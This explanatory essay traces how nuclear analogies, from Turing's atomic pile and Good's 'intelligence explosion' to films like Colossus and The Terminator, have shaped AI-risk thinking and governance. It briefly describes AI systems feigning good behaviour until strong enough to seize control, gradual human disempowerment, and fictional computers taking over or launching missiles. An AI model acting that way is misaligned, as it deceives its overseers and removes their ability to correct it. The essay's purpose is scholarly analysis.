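# How nuclear imagery has shaped thinking about AI risk, and what it obscures

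## What does it mean to think about AI in nuclear terms?

Nuclear framing means describing artificial intelligence (AI), its dangers or its governance by comparison with nuclear technology and its history. Examples include a politician's call for a "Manhattan Project for AI" and a researcher's proposal that inspectors track computer chips as they track uranium. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, judged that nuclear models appear to dominate proposals about global catastrophe and international security. Other efforts use different models, such as the European Union's AI Act, which draws on product safety law.

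### The nuclear history behind the comparison

In nuclear fission, a neutron strikes a heavy atomic nucleus, such as that of uranium, and splits it into two lighter ones, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. Those neutrons can split further nuclei, and if enough of them do, they sustain a chain reaction. A reactor holds the reaction steady to produce heat for years, while a bomb lets it grow out of control within about a millionth of a second.

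Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938. During the Second World War the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the atomic bomb in secret through the Manhattan Project, a government programme that employed more than 100,000 people. The United States tested the first device in July 1945 and dropped one bomb on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki that August. Estimates of the dead by the end of the year range from about 110,000 to 210,000.

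The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the two superpowers armed against each other for the next four decades. *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, which Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) keep up to date for the Federation of American Scientists, puts the peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. Nine countries held roughly 12,187 at the start of 2026, and most of the decline came in the 1990s.

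Through those decades both sides relied on deterrence, which means preventing an act by making the actor expect too much harm from it. Their form of deterrence was mutual assured destruction, in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so neither stood to gain by striking. This logic has always been open to dispute. In the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the institute's director cited the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, as a challenge to it.

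The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons agree not to build them and states that have them agree to move towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear material to check that nobody is diverting it to weapons. Anyone who proposes this system as a model for AI is proposing one that is in some trouble. SIPRI recorded that the treaty's review conference of May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had expired that February.

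### What people mean by AI risk

"AI risk" covers several different worries, and nuclear comparisons suit some better than others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the evidence for policymakers, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to IISD's summary, *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*.

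Misuse is the easiest AI risk to picture. Someone with bad intentions uses an AI system to break into computers or design a biological weapon, and the system does what they ask.

A different worry is that an AI system will be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. In the best-known version, a misaligned system behaves well until it is strong enough to win, then abruptly takes control. This system is often a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. Experts disagree widely about how likely any loss of control is. ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, a digest of the same survey for security professionals, noted that some call it implausible while others think it likely enough to worry about.

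The last worry, set out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), is that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and government for good, without a decisive event or any AI system plotting to seize it. The paper argues that economies and states serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, about 60% of national output has gone to pay for labour for over a century. If AI does the work instead, that dependence weakens, and organisations that keep humans in charge lose ground to competitors that do not. Voters might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but companies that profit from AI would by then have more money with which to influence the state.

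They count that outcome as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers both human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Not everyone accepts the argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, which it describes as a recent addition to a literature that usually has AI systems seizing control rapidly.

### Image, metaphor, analogy and precedent

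A mushroom cloud above an article about AI is an image. It contains no claim to refute, but it may leave a strong impression of what sort of danger the article is about. "Intelligence explosion" is a metaphor for a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress speeds up. The loop might run over an afternoon or over twenty years, but the word "explosion" fits the shorter period much better.

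An analogy becomes an argument when somebody draws a conclusion from it. Psychologists call the familiar side of the comparison the source, or base, and the side that needs explaining the target. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) gives the example of comparing an electric circuit to a plumbing system, where plumbing is the source. The reasoner finds a pattern of relations in the source, matches part of it in the target and fills in the rest with a "candidate inference", a guess that still needs checking. A common nuclear argument is that states slowed the spread of bombs by controlling the enriched uranium or plutonium they require, so states could slow the spread of advanced AI by controlling the specialised chips it requires. The conclusion about AI is the candidate inference, and it can be checked only against facts about chips.

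Such arguments vary enormously in strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes a strong case, in which engineers predict stresses in a structure by measuring water in a model. This works because the same equations govern both. The weakest analogies show only that an idea deserves a hearing. Darwin claimed little more for his analogy between natural selection and farmers' breeding. In a letter quoted in the encyclopedia, he wrote that the analogy, together with what was known of the struggle for existence, made natural selection "in some very slight degree, in itself probable". Nobody has found equations that uranium and AI development share, so most nuclear arguments about AI belong near the weak end. A weak analogy can still suggest a hypothesis that turns out to be right, as Darwin's did, but it took later evidence to establish natural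 selection.

Nuclear history can also serve as a precedent, when researchers study what happened and why, then ask whether the same causes apply to AI. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, examined how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security and concluded that AI developers should not count on secrecy to give them time for safety work. Archives can support or contradict the historical part of such a claim. The inference to AI remains weak because the bomb was invented only once and nobody can rerun the 1940s to see what else might have happened. Several of these historians concede this, as Hatz reported.

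All four forms draw attention to some aspects of their subject and away from others. In *Metaphors We Live By*, first published in 1980, the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that a metaphor hides some aspects of a thing by highlighting others (Lakoff and Johnson 2003). For example, people talk about arguments as if they were wars: they attack positions, defend claims, and win or lose. The comparison captures something real about arguing, but it also makes it easy to forget that an opponent is giving up time in an effort at mutual understanding. Lakoff and Johnson pointed out that if a comparison fitted completely, the two things would be the same.

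### Seven nuclear sources

Writers who think about AI in nuclear terms draw on at least seven parts of nuclear history, and each leads to different advice.

| Source | What people borrow | What it implies for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pile | The early reactor, a stack of uranium and graphite in which a reaction dies out below a threshold and grows above it | Progress may reach a point past which it feeds itself |
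| Bomb | One device that destroys a city in an instant | The danger is a single event, and safety means preventing it |
| Race | The contest to build the bomb before Germany, then the contest with the Soviet Union | Coming second is a disaster, so caution has a price |
| Arsenal | Rival stockpiles that hold each other in check | Rivals can coexist if each can make the other's gamble too costly |
| Treaty | Shared limits, with inspectors to check them | Governments can restrain AI if they can find something to count |
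| Reactor | A hazardous but useful plant that runs under licence | Engineers and regulators can keep the risk tolerable |
| Accident | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | Failures will come from routine operation, and operators must report and study them |

These nuclear images suggest different policies. A minister who thinks of the arms race will want to speed up, while one who thinks of a treaty will look for a way for everyone to slow down. Although bombs and reactors rely on the same physics, a government that sees AI as a bomb will try to keep it out of private hands, while one that sees it as a reactor will write operating rules for private companies. Deterrence also changes when it is applied to AI. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal, takes its name and logic from mutual assured destruction, but the threat is sabotage of a rival's AI project before it succeeds,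 rather than retaliation after an attack.

The sources also suggest different timescales for danger. The bomb suggests harm that arrives at a particular moment. Reactors and accidents leave room for poor maintenance and small errors that accumulate over years, though the accidents people remember also happened on particular dates. A process like the one Kulveit and colleagues described has no single event, like a detonation, to prevent, and it might look like prosperity while it was under way.

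### One comparison among 55

The nuclear comparison is one of many analogies for AI. *AI is Like…* (Matthijs Maas, 2023), a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, catalogues 55 that experts, policymakers and the public have used, and notes what each one emphasises to policymakers. Maas groups them by whether they describe what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an agent, a "stochastic parrot"), how people relate to it (a tool, a slave), what it is for (a weapon, a judge), or what side effects it has (a pollutant, a usurper of human decisions).

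The classification puts nuclear weapons in the group about use, as an example of a "critical strategic asset", with an emphasis on geopolitics, races between states and global proliferation. Catastrophic and existential risk has its own entry, as does the gradual surrender of human autonomy and choice. In this classification, then, comparing AI to nuclear weapons draws attention first to rivalry between states, while the slow loss of control falls under a different entry.

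The catalogue is limited as evidence. Maas called it non-exhaustive, and it does not measure how often people use each comparison. It also treats "metaphor" and "analogy" as more or less interchangeable, reasoning that people process both in similar ways. Maas concluded that a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems right for "intelligence explosion" as a name, but it is less persuasive for arguments, since a person who infers from uranium that inspectors can find hidden chips has made a claim that could be false. The questions Maas recommended are useful in either case: which features does the comparison highlight, does it describe them well, what does it leave out, and what else could AI be compared to?

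In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compared AI with earlier technologies in three ways and thought all three descriptions were true at once. The comparison with nuclear technology highlights AI's irreversible and worldwide dangers. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution presents AI as a general-purpose technology, one that the whole economy uses, and makes wages, skills and who owns the machines the pressing issues. The comparison with personal computers, the internet and mobile phones presents AI as the next step in a fifty-year trend.

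### What the research literature does with the comparison

Unlike Maas, who looked across all comparisons, Hatz looked closely at the nuclear one. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, using terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "atoms for peace" together with "artificial intelligence". She then checked the reference lists of the works she chose. The final 43 works were all mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations, and works that argued only for extending existing international law to particular uses of AI.

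She sorted them by the problem they tried to solve:

- the early development of a transformative technology, especially the years between the discovery of fission and the first test, when scientists could see that a bomb was possible and argued over what to do;
- international security and strategy, including races and deterrence;
- international institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is the favourite model and also the favourite target;
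- safety regulation within countries, where the lessons come from nuclear power stations, often alongside aviation.

Hatz concluded that the nuclear analogy is "not monolithic". One author uses it to think about extinction, while another uses it to design an audit. Earlier studies emphasised the improvised politics of the 1940s, while many of the later ones emphasised treaties, inspections and regulation. Hatz suspected that AI was changing faster than researchers could settle on the right period to study.

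She also defended the comparison against the common complaint that AI and nuclear weapons are too different. Much of the work she reviewed does not need them to be alike. Some authors borrow a vocabulary for strategic rivalry. Others look for warnings, such as the collapse of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Still others point out that statesmen once took such a plan seriously, to gain a hearing for equally ambitious ideas about AI. Her defence is a good answer to critics who assume that every nuclear comparison is a proposal to copy a nuclear policy, but a weaker one to anyone worried about what a comparison hides, because a borrowed vocabulary keeps its blind spots even when no policy is copied.

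The selection of sources also matters here. A review that includes only researchers who looked for lessons in nuclear history and drew recommendations from it will mostly contain people who found the comparison useful. None of the four problem areas is the gradual loss of human influence. That may be due to the search as much as to the analogy, since a researcher who worries about slow change has little reason to start with nuclear weapons.

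## How did nuclear images enter writing about AI?

At least one writer started from the atomic bomb and ended up with a story about humans slowly losing influence. Jack Williamson, an American science fiction author, published "With Folded Hands" in July 1947, less than two years after Hiroshima and eight years before researchers coined the phrase "artificial intelligence".

### Helpful machines and a ruined planet

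Superweapons were a familiar subject by then. H. G. Wells wrote about "atomic bombs" in *The World Set Free* in 1914. In a 1927 novel quoted in Literary Hub's *How Literature Predicted and Portrayed the Atom Bomb*, Pierrepont Noyes imagined people who gain unlimited power to destroy before they have the moral restraint not to use it. After Hiroshima, the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* printed many stories about ultimate weapons. Williamson's story appeared in the same magazine, but its machines do not set out to hurt anyone.

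In *With Folded Hands*, published in *Astounding* in 1947, a man named Underhill sells household robots in a small town until a rival firm opens there. The rival's small black humanoids work for free and follow one rule, the Prime Directive: to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. Underhill's banker, impressed by the newcomers' large deposit, refuses him more credit. The operators of the trucking company that brings his last order have already signed it over to the humanoids. When he drives through a stop light, a humanoid pulls him over, explains that it is helping the police for now, and says every car will soon have a humanoid driver because driving is too dangerous for people. Eventually the humanoids forbid anything risky and operate on the brains of people who resist. Underhill ends the story with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

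The humanoid at the roadside says it is superior to a human being partly because it runs on atomic fission. Fission is also the reason the humanoids exist. According to a science-fiction blog post, Schlock Value's *"With Folded Hands" by Jack Williamson* (2021), their inventor, Sledge, had earlier discovered a force that could set off fission in elements such as silver and iodine. His discovery led to a world war that devastated his planet. He then designed the humanoids to look after people and made sure that nobody could turn them to bad ends, but this also meant that nobody, including Sledge, could stop them.

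Williamson told McCaffery (1991), in *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, that he wrote the story when "the shadow of the atomic bomb" had just fallen over science fiction, and that it grew out of a general feeling that well-meant inventions might prove disastrous in the long run. He also named two other sources. The immediate idea came from an abandoned story about an astronaut whose robot companion was physically tougher than he was. Much later, he decided that the story's emotional force came from his early childhood on a remote ranch, where people he loved had overprotected him.

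The story closely resembles gradual disempowerment, the process that Kulveit and colleagues described. In both, machines displace people by doing the work better and more cheaply, and firms willingly hand themselves over. But the humanoids also share one great brain and a single plan, take over the town within days, and use force on anyone who holds out, none of which Kulveit and colleagues needed for their argument. The story still shows that nuclear fear could lead a writer to worry about comfort and dependence as well as explosions.

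The mathematician Norbert Wiener made a similar connection in *Cybernetics* (1948), his book on control and communication in animals and machines. He wrote that he had realised, long before the public knew of the atomic bomb, that automatic machines were another development of enormous importance for good and evil. He went on to describe an economic danger. The first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, he argued, and the next would devalue the human brain, at least for routine decisions, until people of average ability had nothing to sell that anyone would buy.

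### Turing's atomic pile

Alan Turing borrowed from nuclear physics for a different purpose. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he was answering Ada Lovelace's objection, made in the 1840s, that Charles Babbage's proposed computer could do only what people told it to do. Turing wrote that such a machine might respond to an idea like a piano string struck by a hammer, which sounds and then falls silent. He also compared it to an atomic pile smaller than its critical size, where a neutron entering the pile causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance would probably keep growing "until the whole pile is destroyed".

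In the analogy, the neutron stands for an idea and the pile for a mind. Turing thought that most human minds were subcritical, producing on average less than one idea in reply to each idea they received. A few were supercritical, so one idea could prompt others, which prompted still more, and together these formed a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He then asked whether anyone could build a supercritical machine.

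This passage is about originality. Turing mentioned the destruction of the pile but did not say what would correspond to it in the mind. His supercritical machine has more ideas than people put into it, but it does not redesign itself. He wrote that neither this comparison nor another about peeling an onion was a convincing argument, and that both were better described as "recitations tending to produce belief".

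Turing said in a 1951 lecture that machines might one day take control, but he cited *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel about a society that destroys its machines for fear that they will evolve to dominate it. Other writers used the atomic pile as a warning, above all Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who compared self-improving AI to the first working pile, which Enrico Fermi built in 1942.

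### Where the "intelligence explosion" came from

The word that most clearly suggests a bomb, "explosion," comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes. He used it several years before the paper that made it famous. In a lecture to IBM in December 1958, printed as Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, he imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to design an even better one. He said an "explosion" would clearly occur at that point, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work.

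Good did not know whether the result would be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, roughly as Sledge had done in Williamson's story. He also thought a mechanical brain would probably not be very useful until it was near "the critical size", so the world might pass quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he hoped would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

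The full phrase "intelligence explosion" appeared in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it.

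Good could plausibly have taken the word "explosion" from nuclear weapons, but nobody has proved it. "Critical size" is a term from reactor physics, and Turing had used it for an atomic pile. Elsewhere in the 1965 paper, Good put the phrase "cerebral atomic reactor" in quotation marks while discussing how the brain stops activity in one group of neurons from spreading until the whole cortex fires, so he did sometimes think about minds in reactor terms. But he didn't say in either paper where "explosion" came from, and people in those years also spoke of a population explosion.

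Later writers referred to the bomb more explicitly. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared humanity facing an intelligence explosion to small children playing with a bomb. Good had used the comparison of a reactor, which engineers must keep under control, whereas Bostrom's children have no real use for the bomb and should put it down and find an adult.

The Cold War also affected what Good thought AI was for. He opened the 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat suggests that Good wanted such a machine to rescue people from problems such as the nuclear arms race. This is Barrat's interpretation, since Good did not list the dangers he had in mind. Barrat also found an unpublished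 biographical note from 1998 in which Good recalled writing the sentence during the Cold War and suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction". By then, Good believed that international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over.

### Computers in charge of missiles

While Good was writing about machines that design machines, novelists and film-makers were using deterrence as the basis for plots in which computers control nuclear weapons. The literary scholar Paul Brians explained in *Nuclear Holocausts* that a commander has to convince the enemy he is willing to fight a war that would be catastrophic for his own country. A machine that launches automatically would solve that problem, because launching would not depend on anyone's resolve. It would also make it easier to start a war by accident, a possibility Brians considered a peculiar feature of the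 nuclear age.

Wiener had already warned in a 1960 article in *Science* that a computer trained on war games would pursue whatever its programmers had defined as victory. If the definition was wrong, it might achieve that victory at the cost of everything its owners cared about, including their nation's survival. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a device that will destroy all life if anyone attacks, but has not yet told anyone about it. The danger comes from the people who built the device, which has no intelligence, and from the American general who sends bombers without knowing that it exists.

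In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the American government hands control of its missiles to a computer sealed inside a mountain so that nobody can interfere with it. The computer discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. The combined machine then takes charge of the world, promises an end to war, famine and disease, and tells its designer that people will come to love it. A year before the novel, I. J. Good had written that ultraintelligent machines would be feared, respected and "perhaps even loved".

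In that story the danger is the machine, but Colossus rules only because people gave it an arsenal of missiles and deliberately made that decision irreversible. Its makers also gave it the aim of preventing war. Like Williamson's humanoids, it keeps people safe by taking away their freedom. The humanoids make themselves useful first, while Colossus threatens people from the start.

In *WarGames* (1983), people are more to blame than the machine. Military leaders replace missile silo crews with a computer after some crews fail to launch in a drill. A teenager breaks into the system while looking for video games and starts a simulated nuclear war. Officers mistake the simulation for a real attack, and the computer, which cannot tell the game from reality, tries to launch the missiles to win. In the end it plays through every possible war and stops after learning that nobody wins any of them,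 which its owners had failed to learn.

President Ronald Reagan watched the film in June 1983, the weekend it came out. According to *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war by the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications, which gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting them. Members of Congress also discussed the film when they drafted the first federal law against computer crime.

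*WarGames* influenced government policy on hacking, but there is no similar record of it changing who could launch missiles or how officials thought about intelligent machines. Real false alarms had also gone differently from the film, in which generals gave away the job of correcting the machine's errors. In November 1979, the computers at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a huge Soviet strike because someone had loaded a training scenario into the live system. Officers checked the radar and satellite data, found no missiles and called off the alert.

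James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) leaves little room for such corrections. Skynet, a defence computer that the military trusts to run everything, becomes intelligent, decides in a microsecond that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war to exterminate them. People are at fault for trusting Skynet, but they have no chance to notice the mistake. The danger is the machine itself, and nuclear weapons are the first tool it uses. Skynet has since become shorthand for AI catastrophe. Anyone who gets their picture of AI risk from the film will imagine a system that turns hostile and destroys civilisation on the same day.

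### Rutherford, Szilard and the experts who were wrong

AI researchers mostly took their nuclear comparisons from history. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, tells one of their favourite stories in *Human Compatible* (2019). On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, read about the speech in *The Times* the next morning, went for a walk and thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons. In Russell's telling, the problem went from impossible to essentially solved in under a day. He uses the story to argue that people should not rely on experts who say that superhuman AI is impossible or far away.

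When Rutherford publicly dismissed nuclear energy, he was discussing experiments in which physicists fired particles at atoms, and he was right that those used far more energy than they released. In a 2011 article in *Physics in Perspective*, the historian John Jenkin argued that Rutherford was less dismissive in private, and that he had quietly advised a senior British official to keep an eye on nuclear energy.

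Szilard had thought of a mechanism but had no material that would make it work. He patented the idea and spent years looking for a suitable element. According to Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), Szilard was so discouraged by December 1938 that he wrote to the British Admiralty to suggest withdrawing the patent. That same week, chemists in Berlin were finding the first evidence of fission in uranium. The account of the walk is based on Szilard's recollections years later.

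The corrected story still supports part of Russell's argument, because a great expert's public dismissal was poor evidence about what would be possible a decade later. But the story does not show that such problems get solved overnight, since nearly twelve years separated Szilard's walk from the first nuclear test. It is also only one example, remembered because the expert was wrong. Few people tell stories about the many cases in which experts correctly dismissed an idea.

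Szilard also interested researchers because he had tried to prevent a catastrophe before the technology existed. Katja Grace studied his efforts in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the long-term risks of AI. Szilard had urged other physicists to keep their fission results secret so that German scientists could not use them, and had tried to alert governments. According to Hatz, Grace found that his success was limited or ambiguous at best. His campaign for secrecy probably made physicists more aware of how others might use their work and helped prepare the way for later censorship, but a research group in Paris published its measurements in 1939 anyway.

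Secrecy could also reveal information. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on fission. He guessed that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme.

Toby Ord argued in a 2022 study that AI developers would need a long lead over competitors if they left most safety work until shortly before they built a very powerful system. Some people had suggested this plan because developers would by then know what the system looked like. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, Ord expected key ideas to leak at about the rate they had in the 1940s. Rivals would then be close behind, leaving little time for safety. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied the failure of international control after the war, argued in 2021 that secrecy also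 damages an organisation's ability to think through its decisions and destroys the trust that rivals need to cooperate.

These studies are more useful than the Rutherford anecdote because each examines how something worked as well as how it turned out. Ord's conclusion also seems likely to hold for AI companies, whose staff change jobs often and do not live on a closed site. It is less certain that leaked ideas would let a rival catch up, since the rival would also need the chips and the skill to use them.

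### Oppenheimer and the statement of 2023

Rhodes's book became a favourite of people who work on AI, probably because its first half is about a small international community of scientists who follow an interesting problem for its own sake and slowly realise what they are about to make possible. In 2023 the journalist Charlie Warzel interviewed Rhodes for *The Atlantic* about the book's popularity with people in AI. That summer Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* spent time at Anthropic, an AI company that describes safety as its main purpose, and met employees who compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos.

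Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* came out the same month. Nolan said in interviews that leading AI researchers had told him they were living through their own "Oppenheimer moment". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that the film had failed to inspire children to become physicists, as he had hoped it would. A few months earlier, he had pointed out to a *New York Times* reporter that he and Oppenheimer shared a birthday, and had paraphrased Oppenheimer's view that technology happens because it is possible.

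In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about the details could still sign.

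The sentence makes a narrower comparison than the films do. It calls for giving AI as much attention as nuclear war, but leaves open how the harm would happen. It also lists pandemics, which spread over months through ordinary contact between people. Someone who feared a slow loss of human influence could have signed it honestly, provided they thought that loss might end in extinction. But the sentence was too short to explain any of this, and newspapers and broadcasters around the world reported it as a warning that AI was as dangerous as nuclear war.

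### Seriousness, urgency and flattery

The nuclear comparison helps the people who use it make a strange claim respectable. "Software might cause human extinction" sounds like science fiction, but most people accept that nuclear war is a serious matter and that governments should plan for it. The comparison also conveys urgency, because only a few years passed between the discovery of fission and Hiroshima. And it offers scientists a choice of moral roles. Szilard raised the alarm, and Oppenheimer led the work and later had doubts. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos in 1944 once it was clear that Germany was not going to build a bomb.

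Critics answer that the roles are flattering. A programmer who worries about being the next Oppenheimer has already assumed that the work is as important as Oppenheimer's. Companies benefit from that assumption too, because a technology that could destroy the world may appeal to investors and generals. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product but says the results will be terrible. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made a related complaint in 2023 about an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They said the letter helped to exaggerate the technology's powers and drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power.

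This criticism explains why some people might like the comparison, but it cannot show that they are wrong about the danger. People can exaggerate their own importance and still be building something dangerous, as several Manhattan Project scientists did. Not everyone who uses the comparison benefits from it, either. For years, when people asked Hinton how he could work on potentially dangerous technology, he paraphrased Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it. When he left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, he told *The New York Times* that he no longer said this.

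The history is also less flattering than the legend, because the scientists had a great deal of influence over whether the bomb got built but very little over what happened to it afterwards. Fearing a German bomb, Szilard helped to write the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged President Roosevelt to take an interest in uranium. In July 1945 he organised a petition against using the American bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender. About 70 scientists signed, and President Truman probably never saw it. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954 after opposing the hydrogen bomb.

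The criticism is more convincing when it concerns whose views count. In the story of the atomic scientists, the people who build the bomb also understand the danger and agonise over it, so it seems natural to ask them what to do. The residents of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the people who lived downwind of the test sites have no say in that story. An account of AI that follows the same pattern will have laboratory heads as its main characters and may include little about the clerks, patients and voters whose lives the technology changes.

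### From the scientists to the inspectors

Grace, Ord, and Zaidi and Dafoe all wrote about the bomb's early years, but much of the newer work that Hatz reviewed draws on later institutions. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), for example, takes its name from "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology. Other scholars study arms control treaties, the American agency that licenses reactors, the law on who pays after a nuclear accident, or the reports that plant operators must file when something goes wrong.

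The change in period also shifts attention from scientists to companies and regulators. People who study Szilard ask what a few far-sighted scientists should do before a technology exists, while people who study reactor licensing ask what a company must prove before it can operate, and who will check. The licensing questions suit a technology that a billion people already use. But the shift is only a tendency. Researchers were comparing military AI with Cold War arms control by 2016, and in 2024 Emery-Xu and colleagues revived a 1946 plan for international control of dangerous technology.

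By 2026 people were using the comparison for very different aims. American officials had adopted the Manhattan Project as a model for speeding up AI research. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for restrictions in January by saying that selling advanced chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The same month, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that Manhattan Project veterans founded in 1945, moved its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight. The magazine introduced the clock in 1947, a month before Williamson's story appeared, to show how close the world was to nuclear war. The people who set it now include AI among their reasons.

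## Is self-improving AI like a nuclear chain reaction?

The chain reaction is unusual among metaphors for AI because it includes a definite number. This is the multiplication factor, k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. After n generations, the number of fissions per generation is multiplied by k to the power n. If k is 0.9, a thousand fissions dwindle to fewer than one within 66 generations. If k is 1.1, a thousand become nearly 14 million after 100 generations. Given enough generations, a small difference in k around 1 therefore determines whether the reaction dies out or keeps growing.

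### Fermi's pile

Enrico Fermi's team built Chicago Pile-1 under the stands of a university sports ground, using uranium and about 45,000 blocks of graphite. Graphite slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium. Each new layer raised k, because a neutron had more uranium to hit before it escaped. Wooden rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept k below 1 while the team worked. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), a technical report on self-improving AI, recounts Fermi's calculation that without the rods the pile would go critical (k would reach 1) between layers 56 and 57.

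On 2 December 1942 the team drew out the last rod in steps of about six inches. After each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off. This always happens in a pile below the threshold, because stray neutrons keep starting chains and each chain dies out after producing 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. At 3:25 in the afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. The count doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, so it went through 14 doublings and grew by a factor of 16,384.

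The pile's k was only about 1.0006, and it was producing about half a watt when Fermi shut it down. Another hour of doubling would in theory have taken it past 500 million watts, but it would have destroyed itself long before then.

At a k of 1.0006, the count takes about 1,155 generations to double. It doubled in two minutes, so the average generation lasted about a tenth of a second, even though most neutrons in graphite cause their next fission within about a thousandth of a second. Delayed neutrons raised the average. When uranium splits, it releases more than 99% of the neutrons at once, and physicists call these prompt neutrons. The other 0.65% or so come later from the fragments, which go on decaying for seconds or minutes. Without the delayed neutrons, Fermi's pile would have been below the threshold. Yudkowsky, who rounds their share to 0.6%, puts k for the prompt neutrons alone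 at 0.9946. The reaction could therefore grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived, which gave people time to push a rod back in.

That protection ends when k passes about 1.0065. The prompt neutrons can then sustain the reaction by themselves, so the delayed ones no longer limit how fast it grows. Yudkowsky calculates that a pile with a k of 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone would have doubled its output every tenth of a second. If each generation takes a thousandth of a second, the doubling time is closer to one second, which would still have been too fast for Fermi to react.

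A runaway reactor does not explode like a nuclear bomb. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), blurs this difference when it describes a margin of 0.65% between a reactor and a nuclear explosion. A reactor that exceeds that margin heats up until it melts or steam blows it apart, and either stops the reaction. In January 1961, an operator at a small army reactor in Idaho pulled a control rod out too far. The surge lasted a few thousandths of a second and killed all three men present, but the building around the reactor remained standing.

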